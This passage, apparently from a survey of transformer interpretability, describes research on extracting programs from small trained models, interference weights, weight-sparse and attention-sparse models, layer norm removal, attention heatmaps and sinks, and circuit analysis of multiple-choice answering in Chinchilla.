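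Later in training, the model was about equally accurate, but the extracted program was different. In the later program, an MLP combines the current token and the two before it into one variable, with a separate value for every possible triple. The vocabulary has 16 numbers and four markers, so the variable has 8,000 possible values and the selector matrix that compares triples has 64 million entries. The program is still nine lines long, but one line refers to this matrix, which is too large to read in full. Huang and colleagues plot only its top left corner.

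### Sorting numbers and checking brackets

The sorting model has one layer and one head. It reads a list such as 10 15 4 9 and writes the numbers in order. In its selector matrix, each number gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than itself, and the separator gives them to the smallest numbers. After writing 4, the model therefore attends mostly to 9, with perhaps some weight on 10. The MLP then picks out the number with the most attention. The model writes one number at a time, so it doesn't need to compute the full order.

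No number in the list is larger than 15, so after 15 the attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to promote the end marker. The library has a function that keeps only the largest entry, but it failed the test for this MLP, presumably because it can't detect the end of the list. The final program matches the model on 90% of inputs, just enough to count as a success.

In the program for brackets nested at most four deep, the MLP works from the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. No primitive matched this MLP either, so Huang and colleagues display sample inputs and outputs. In this task the model marks every token that could come next, and a positive logit means that a token is allowed. Five of the samples, with the shares converted back into counts, are:

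| Brackets so far | Shares: opening, closing, start | Logit for opening | Logit for closing | Logit for end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 1 | 270 | −96 | 247 |
| one opening | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 52 | 18 | −21 |
| one opening, one closing | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 83 | −33 | 80 |
| four opening | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | −10 | 6 | −9 |
| five opening, one closing | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 | −7 | 6 | −9 |

The signs are right in every row. For example, with four brackets open, the only legal next token is a closing bracket. This is convincing evidence for the inputs shown, but a sample can't establish that the MLP follows the rule on every input. Long strings are the hardest because one more bracket in a string of 150 changes each share by less than one percentage point. The original model was 98.3% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 tokens.

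Other programs are simpler. For strings made of a run of a's, then b's, and so on up to e's, the program uses no attention, only a single table of which letters can follow the current one. A model that counts from one number to another uses a shifted diagonal to map each number to the next, while its heads find where to start and stop. For even-length strings of 0s, the model compares the current position with that of the start marker and allows the string to end when the difference is even.

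### Which models gave up a program

Huang and colleagues used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They trained models of one, two or four layers on strings of up to 50 tokens, with many combinations of width, number of heads and training settings. For each task they kept the model that did best on longer strings, and some others for comparison. They counted a model as length-generalising if it got at least 90% of strings of 101 to 150 tokens entirely right.

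| Kind of task | Length-generalising: program extracted | Not length-generalising: program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal language | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Model size had surprisingly little effect on the extracted programs. For the task of identifying the most frequent letter, the program from a one-layer model shrank from 56 lines to three, and the program from a four-layer model shrank from 16 million lines to the same three. Yet when two models of similar size were trained on the same task, one could yield a short program and the other none.

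The pattern fits a theory proposed by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, that a transformer is likely to stay accurate on longer strings if a short RASP program can solve the task. Later researchers made the idea more precise using C-RASP, a dialect that counts tokens and compares the counts. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs without position variables compute the same functions as C-RASP, provided that their results are rounded and their weights restricted. Even when a task has a suitable program, a model could solve it in some other way, so extracting a program is a more direct test of what the trained model does.

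The counts somewhat overstate the strength of the test. Three of the nine programs for formal languages use no attention. One of them, for strings that contain only 1s, always gives the same output, since another 1 or the end of the string is always allowed. The 90% requirement applies to the pruned model, and replacing its matrices with primitives can reduce the match further. The match fell from 92% to 80% for a program for three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one for counting. Both tasks have a second program, from a different model, that stays above 90%.

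### Ten random seeds

For each of the eight algorithmic tasks that worked, Huang and colleagues chose one design and trained it from ten random starting points.

| Task | Length-generalising | Program extracted | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved votes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
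| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The graph in the fourth column shows which components remain connected after pruning. For the most frequent letter task, seven different graphs led to the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step. This gives the program a clear advantage over the graph for someone who wants to know what a model computes.

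For other tasks, the programs vary between models. The seven copying models without repeated pairs gave four different programs, and the nine reverse-copying models also gave four. Even when two reverse-copying models had identical graphs, the matrices in their programs had an average correlation of only 0.67, compared with 0.96 for sorting. A single published program therefore reliably shows how this kind of model finds the most frequent letter, but shows only one of the ways it can copy in reverse.

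The table also contains exceptions to Bakalova's statement that models that do not length-generalise "cannot be decompiled". Two of the ten models for interleaved votes gave programs although none of the ten generalised, and at least one reverse-copying model did the same. Three copying models generalised but gave no program. Across the 80 models, extraction and length generalisation each succeeded 56 times, but for at least six models only one of the two succeeded.

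### What a failed extraction says about a model

Huang and colleagues suggest that models without an extracted program rely on more entangled mechanisms that aren't like programs. If so, extraction would fail because of how the model works. It could also fail because the method needs fixed layer norm divisors, a small set of sufficient connections and a successful search.

The researchers checked one alternative explanation. The software has to reproduce a model's answers on strings of up to 150 tokens. Any correct program will match a model that is correct on those strings, but if the model is wrong, the program has to reproduce its mistakes, which may follow no simple rule. The researchers therefore took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but poor on strings of 101 to 150 tokens, and repeated the first stage of pruning using only strings of up to 50 tokens.

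The software could then simplify three of the six models, so the long strings had caused the earlier failures for those three. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero with fixed layer norm divisors, even though the models themselves were almost perfect on these strings. This is the best evidence for the researchers' view, because this time the software only had to match correct answers. The successful simplifications don't explain why the models fail on longer strings, since layer norm starts to matter there.

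They also tried pruning with the original layer norm in place. Most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% match accuracy, so layer norm wasn't the only obstacle.

Other failures are less informative. The addition model got only 50% of answers right at training lengths, and the parity model, which was trained to determine whether the number of 1s is even or odd, got 94%. Neither had fully learned its task, so it is unsurprising that neither contained a clean program for it. Ten of the other failures on algorithmic tasks are snapshots of two models partway through training, so they are less independent than failures from separate models would be.

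The main difficulty for the researchers' view is that models generalised on five formal languages without yielding a program. The researchers have a good answer for one of these languages. Its strings must end with a 0 followed only by 2s, so the model has to remember the last symbol that wasn't a 2. C-RASP can't express this rule, and other researchers have found that transformers make mistakes on it when the test strings are chosen to be difficult. The model's perfect score may therefore reflect an easy test, in which the strings were longer than in training but otherwise similar.

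That answer doesn't work for the model of brackets nested at most three deep, which was perfectly accurate but needed its original layer norm. A short program for depth three surely exists, since changing the limit in the depth-four program would give one. The model may have found another solution, or it may run much the same algorithm with layer norm performing part of the computation. The failed extraction doesn't show which.

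Better theory could help distinguish tasks that have no suitable program from tasks where the model didn't find one. Hahn's *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives a complete account of which regular languages transformers can generalise on, with an efficient procedure for deciding each case. All 17 formal languages in the study are regular. If transformers can generalise on a language according to the procedure, and a trained model does, a failed extraction is more likely to be due to that model or the software than to the language.

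Huang, Bakalova and colleagues describe the method more modestly in their conference slides. They restrict it to models that run RASP algorithms, and list length generalisation and replaceable layer norm as conditions for using it.

### Why the researchers stopped at small models

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did not apply the method to any large language models, although their lay summary begins with the limits of those models. They wanted to find out whether transformers learn RASP-like algorithms at all, and they say that models trained on one task at a time offer the most direct test. They consider it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because such a model learns from text that involves grammar, facts about the world and many different tasks.

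They think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular subtasks. As evidence, they cite induction heads, which other researchers have found in real language models and which do essentially the same thing as the copying program. They leave the search for other subprograms to future work.

The GPT-2-style position vectors are another restriction. The researchers chose them because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for that design. They add that many of the extracted programs don't use positions.

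Automatic pruning might still find a small subprogram in a large model, but its tables would be hard to display because they grow rapidly with vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 20 tokens, the table for comparing triples has 64 million entries. With 50,000 tokens, a variable holding one triple would have 125 trillion entries, and the table for comparing its values would be far larger.

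## Tiny language models and models altered to be easier to read

Copying a string or sorting numbers takes only a few variables, and the models that learn these tasks have enough dimensions for all of them. But even a tiny language model has to learn thousands of regularities about which tokens follow which, and its residual stream has far fewer dimensions than that. Researchers call a property the model tracks, such as "this text is French", a feature, and usually think of it as a direction in the residual stream. When features outnumber dimensions, they are in superposition, like the position variables in the compressed Tracr model. Superposition fills the weight tables with entries that serve no purpose.

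### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model tracks French text, Python code and text in capitals, and each of these features should raise the logit of one token: "le", "def" and "ING". With three dimensions, each feature could have its own, and the table of features against tokens would be zero except on the diagonal. With two dimensions, French can write (1, 0) and code (0, 1), but capitals has to share, so let it write (0.6, 0.8). The unembedding reads "le" along (1, 0), "def" along (0, 1.5) and "ING" along (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each written vector by each reading vector gives the table:

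| Feature | "le" | "def" | "ING" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Code | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capitals | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The entries off the diagonal are interference. Most are harmless here because the right token still has the highest score in its row. But capitals raise the score of "def" by 1.2 and that of "ING" by only 1.0, so the table alone gives the wrong answer for text in capitals. If another path through the model lowers "def" by 0.5 there, the model answers correctly, but the table still contains the 1.2. Someone who sorted the row by size would conclude that the model expects Python code after capitals.

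### Interference in a trained model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found entries like this in a transformer they trained at the AI company Anthropic. The model has one layer, four heads, a residual stream 256 numbers wide, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code. It has no layer norm, so its path expansion is exact. To make the MLP readable, they replaced it with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. They kept the transcoder's error as a separate term.

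Multiplying out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million "virtual weights". About 105 million of these are entries in the four heads' selector matrices. The table from current token to next token has 16.8 million entries, but it is the product of two matrices with about a million numbers each, so training can't set its entries independently.

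Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. Helpfulness is how much the loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. They count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". In the token table, the largest weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths outweigh it, so it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and the little effect it has is harmful. Sorting by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second. The projected logits of whole paths are also a poor guide to the prediction. The highest logit is for " Mrs" in the direct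 path, "ely" in attention and "ATION" in the MLP, while "E" is the only token with a fairly high logit in all three.

Large weights can also be very helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are on the Chinese full stop and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. In another case, a feature that responds to line breaks in code has its largest positive weights from position vectors, but the attention path brings in position information that almost exactly cancels them. The large weights alone therefore make the feature seem more dependent on position than it is.

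When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of virtual weights across the whole model, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing interference still leaves a table too large for anyone to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were tiny. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, assuming that removing one weight doesn't change the effect of removing another. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the model has parameters. They suspect that the features need to change, for example by grouping tokens into languages or parts of speech. Measuring helpfulness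 also takes a lot of computation, even for one layer, and they don't expect their scores to scale easily to the largest models.

In an earlier paper, *Beyond Self-Attention*, Pather (2024) tried to explain a small language model without using weight tables. The model has six layers and about 10 million parameters, and was trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For a given ten-character prompt, Pather searched the plays for other strings whose MLP outputs in a given layer are similar to the prompt's, then counted which characters follow them. For "And only l", the search finds 94 strings for the first layer, all ending in "y l", such as "l gladly l". The next character is "i" after 39% of them and "o" after 25%, while the model assigns these letters probabilities of 44% and 20%.

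The first layer alone is often not enough to approximate the model's prediction. For "hing tremb", it favours "e", but the full model assigns "l" a probability of 99.9%. A weighted sum over all six layers gives "l" a probability of 99.7%. Over 20,000 prompts, the average Hellinger distance between this approximation and the model was 0.17, on a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for no overlap. By the same measure, models retrained from other random starting points differed from the original by about 0.11.

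The match is good, but the test is easy because Pather tuned the layers' weights by hand and the prompts come from the same plays as the matching strings. Each prompt therefore counts as one of its own matches and contributes its real continuation. The lists of strings give a reader a quick idea of what a layer responds to, but not how the layer recognises it.

### Training with most weights at zero

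Researchers can also make a model easier to read by training it to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Over roughly the first half of training, they reduced the share they kept, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many dimensions.

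Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. Circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's parts badly damaged performance, so the model needed them.

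The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to draw in full. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark, and a later attention head carries the result to the end of the string:

| Part of the circuit | String opens with a double mark | String opens with a single mark |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron that detects quotation marks | positive | positive |
| Neuron that detects the type of mark | positive | negative |
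| Attention head at the end of the string | attends to the opening mark, copies a positive value | attends to the opening mark, copies a negative value |
| Prediction | double | single |

The head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so its attention pattern would be the same for both kinds of string, and only the copied value distinguishes them. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit without starting from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks list nesting depth, whose channels have 283 connections. Each of the three circuits they explained took a researcher about a day.

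Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a worse loss. Widening it while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Chips process solid blocks of numbers efficiently, but a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

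### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories and also found smaller circuits in sparse models. The difference was clear on two tasks and less clear on a third. But the search for a small circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use. Drori set a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while correctly choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

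One of the pronoun circuits has an especially misleading attention pattern. A head that attends strongly from the last token to the name in the full model attends evenly to every token in the circuit, because the search removed everything that computes its queries and keys. The circuit still works because the values the head averages are close to zero except at the name. In a circuit for another task, a node that is positive on male names in the full model is instead negative on female names.

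Circuits can also generalise differently from the full model. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names had different genders. Many of the 77 successful searches produced a circuit that almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of same-gender prompts right.

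These faults are in the search, so they don't show that training with sparse weights is a mistake. Drori also replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori suspects may give more faithful circuits. But the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes with averages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

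### Browsing neurons and single weights

Anyone can explore OpenAI's sparse Python model on the website Neuronpedia. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a browser that shows one MLP neuron in the middle of the screen, with lines for the residual stream dimensions it reads and writes. Neurons that share those dimensions appear at the sides with automatically generated labels. Each neuron also has a page showing the code that produces its most positive and most negative activations, because both signs are meaningful. For example, one neuron is positive on the keyword "for" and negative on the function "sorted". The browser covers only the MLPs, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna warn that they have not fully validated it. Drori's circuit viewer shows activations in both the full model and the circuit, so users can spot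 a node whose role has changed.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) created a second site, Weightpedia, which covers individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write short Python functions to predict those places. They then tested the best function on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

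| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

One weight in the Python model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seems to just detect numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. The ranking of the four models was the same whichever language model wrote the functions. Most of the weights still have no reliable description, partly because the functions use only nearby tokens. A description also covers only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

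### Switching off most attention

Sparse weights require training a model from scratch, but researchers can make attention patterns sparse in an existing model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each pair of positions in every head a gate that opens or closes depending on the query and the key. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. They trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to a fixed target.

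| Model | Parameters | Original loss | Target loss | Attention weights still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The remaining weights in a row no longer have to add up to 1, and most rows in the GPT-2 patterns are empty.

The effect is easiest to see in a toy model that adds two-digit numbers and has four layers with one head each. The model adds correctly whether it is trained ordinarily or with a penalty on open gates. With ordinary training, its attention is spread over the whole prompt. With the penalty, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the digits it comes from and in the second layer to any carry.

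Draye and colleagues counted the attention heads needed to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the correct letter when copying a string. This took 61 heads in the ordinary model and nine in the altered one, and most of those nine had clear induction patterns. Across their other tasks, the altered models required 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. In the altered models' attention patterns, a blank cell means no information passes between those two positions.

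### Removing layer norm

Layer norm is another obstacle that researchers can remove by training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced its changing divisor with a fixed average in all four sizes of GPT-2. Replacing every layer norm at once ruins the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. An extra penalty kept the vectors at different positions similar in size.

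| Model | Original loss | Further training, layer norm kept | Further training, layer norm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The losses are for web text like that used in the further training. The altered models have lower losses than the originals on this text, but the fairer comparison is with models that had the same further training and kept layer norm. Compared with those, removing layer norm raises the loss by between 0.01 and 0.07, and training for longer doesn't eliminate the difference.

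On a broader collection of text, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. A tiny share of the text caused the high average, and the altered model's median loss was only slightly higher than the original's. When Baroni and colleagues left out passages containing tokens that never occur in the web text, the altered model averaged 2.40 and the original 2.37.

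Direct logit attribution normally treats layer norm's divisor as fixed, although removing a head's output would change it. As a result, the attributed effects of heads in the original GPT-2 Small differed from their true direct effects by about 49% on average, compared with zero in the altered model. The altered models also meet the condition for Huang and colleagues' exact translation into D-RASP, though the programs would be far too long to write out.

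### From the altered model to the ordinary one

These models are worth studying in their own right, but people mostly want to understand the models they already use. Changing a model's design can change its algorithm, as happened when Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from a model that finds the larger of two numbers. Draye and colleagues checked how much their training had changed GPT-2. On two tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. For individual attention weights, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They don't regard this as a failure, since they wanted the model to reorganise its computation, but it means that a clean pattern from the altered GPT-2 is poor evidence about attention in the original.

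Layer norm removal is a milder change, since it needs only 300 to 800 steps of further training. Baroni and colleagues think the altered models have similar internals to the originals but advise caution in using them as stand-ins. One known difference is that the neurons researchers have linked to how confident GPT-2's predictions are become inactive without layer norm.

The best evidence that the sparse model and ordinary models share a mechanism comes from nested lists. In the sparse model, one head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and another head uses the average to decide between one closing bracket and two. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake, as expected if they also rely on an average, although other mechanisms could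 fail on long lists too.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model at each layer. To test the connection between the models, they used text with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's activation for the type of mark to "single" and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, intended to make the ordinary model treat a line of code beginning with "return" as one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer ordinary model, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

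## Attention displays in large language models

Most attention heatmaps come from ordinary language models that nobody has retrained to be easier to interpret. Their attention weights are as easy to record as a small model's but harder to interpret, because a large model has thousands of heads and most of them operate on vectors that earlier layers have changed.

### Early viewers and the dispute over explanation

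*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced an open-source viewer for two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The viewer has three levels of detail. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head's attention pattern, the attention-head view draws lines between the words of one input, and the neuron view shows how each number in the query and key vectors contributes to an attention score. The largest BERT model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one sentence produces 384 patterns.

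Some of GPT-2's heads had patterns that were easy to describe. One attended to the previous word, and another attended less to more distant words. A third linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor", which Vig saw as a possible source of gender bias. But users couldn't alter the model in the viewer, so they couldn't check whether that head affected what GPT-2 wrote. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a later viewer that plots queries and keys together, so users can compare all the heads at once.

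Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mostly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer added before the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

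Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not always change the prediction. On film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.37 with a measure based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" instead gave the same prediction. Exceptions included hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

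Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights were unrealistic, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text. A real model has to compute its weights for every text with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the tasks barely needed attention. When they made the weights equal in a model that separates world news from business news, its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

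Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversaries, models that had to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, which partly supports Jain and Wallace, although the attention weights differed less from the original's than when they were chosen separately for each text. To test whether the weights were useful in themselves, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. The table shows that model's F1 scores.

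| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentiment of sentences | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights are much less useful. But a model can reach the same prediction with different weights, so a heatmap's explanation may be plausible without being the only one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to measure that.

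For transformers, researchers now usually ask the narrower question of where a particular head gets its information and what it does with it. Jain and Wallace suggested that a heatmap labelled with the original words can mislead in a recurrent network, because the vector at each word already contains information from other words. Their suggestion is still relevant to transformers.

### Attention sinks

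When an attention head in a language model has nothing useful to attend to, it usually puts most of its weight on the first token, as heads in Tracr's compiled models do. This token is often a marker for the start of the text. Vig called this behaviour "null attention", and researchers now call such a token an attention sink.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measures attention sinks in three Llama 3.1 models by counting the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average.

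| Parameters | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70 billion | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405 billion | 16,128 | 78% |

Other models also have attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that puts 46.7% of its attention on the first token, and 83% in one layer.

A sink can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little to a head's output, because the head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, the content it reads from that position. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to an apostrophe if that was the previous token, and otherwise to the start marker. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plotted, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. If a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.9 and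 an apostrophe 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5, their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The apostrophe then contributes more, although its cell in the heatmap is paler.

A better display multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector, a measure that *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) credits to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020). Deleting the first column would be risky, because researchers disagree about whether attention sinks can carry information. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* cites work that distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that sinks hold global information about the input.

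*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that the first token is a natural sink because every later position can read it, while it can't read any of them. Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they stop attention from blending the vectors at different positions too much. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had also removed the start marker. In small models they trained on texts of different lengths, sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones.

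*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on a task where the model must respond only to a trigger token, any accurate softmax model of the kind studied needs a strong sink at all other positions. Models that replaced softmax with a function that allows weights of zero solved the task without a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys ways to reduce sinks, including changes to softmax and gates that control a head's output. But removing a sink from a model that already depends on it can severely harm its performance. Barbero and colleagues trained one model with a start marker always in first place, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they left the marker out.

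### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In 2023, most studies of circuits used models no larger than GPT-2. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely above chance, while the large model did so 68% of the time.

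Direct logit attribution identified 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that together supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. To test this result, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced these components' outputs with those from a question with a different answer. The model mostly switched to the second question's answer, so the 45 components carry most of the information about which letter to choose.

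The researchers then plotted the heads' attention, weighted by the length of the value vectors, and found four rough groups:

- Some attend to the letter of the correct answer.
- Some attend about equally to all four letters.
- Some attend mostly to one particular letter, whether or not it is correct.
- Some attend to the last few tokens and probably amplify information that is already there.

The heads attend to the letters themselves, which come before the answer texts and so can't contain information about them. This pattern rules out the explanation that the model copies each letter to the text of its answer and then reads the letter from there. Lieberum and colleagues also found heads in earlier layers that attend to the text of the correct answer and pass information to the final position, where the heads that attend to the letters use it to find the right one.

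It was harder to work out what those heads compare. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective on ordinary questions. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clear clusters, like the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the clusters stood for first, second, third and fourth in a list, and tested this by changing the prompts.

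| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers | almost no difference |
| No introductory sentence | almost no difference |
| Random capital letters in place of A to D | a third to half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers in place of letters | the heads contribute little, and the model does badly anyway |

The clusters therefore partly represent position in a list, but they also depend on the familiar letters. The researchers wrote short pseudocode for the heads, with variables such as the number of the correct item, and warned that the variable names are only approximate. They couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

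### From tables of tokens to tables of features

A token-by-token selector matrix couldn't have shown how Chinchilla's heads identify the correct answer, because "B" is the same token whether or not it is correct. The table needs rows and columns for features, such as "this is the correct answer". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) redescribes familiar heads in terms of features. A copying head turns a feature X into "say X", and a previous-token head turns it into "the previous token was X". An induction head's QK table matches X at the query with "the previous token was X" at the key.

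Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to compute these entries in a large model, called QK attribution. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few active features from a long list. If the features f at the query position have activations a, and the features g at the key position have activations b, then

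score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ · bₙ · (fₘᵀ · QK · gₙ) + terms for biases and errors

This is the same expansion that produces the selector matrices in small models, with features in place of tokens and positions. Suppose the query has one active feature, "about to name an aunt", with activation 2. The key has two, "name of an aunt" with activation 3 and "capitalised word" with activation 1. If the table's entries for the two pairs are 0.8 and 0.1, multiplying each by its pair's activations gives contributions of 4.8 and 0.2 to the attention score, so almost all of the score for this position comes from the "name of an aunt" feature.

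*HeadVis*, Anthropic's later tool, draws on 10 million features, so a full table of feature pairs would have 100 trillion entries for each head. QK attribution avoids building such a table by computing only the pairs that are active at two chosen positions. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* describes an attempt to build tables for one middle layer of another model from only about 16,000 features, which still gives over 250 million possible pairs.

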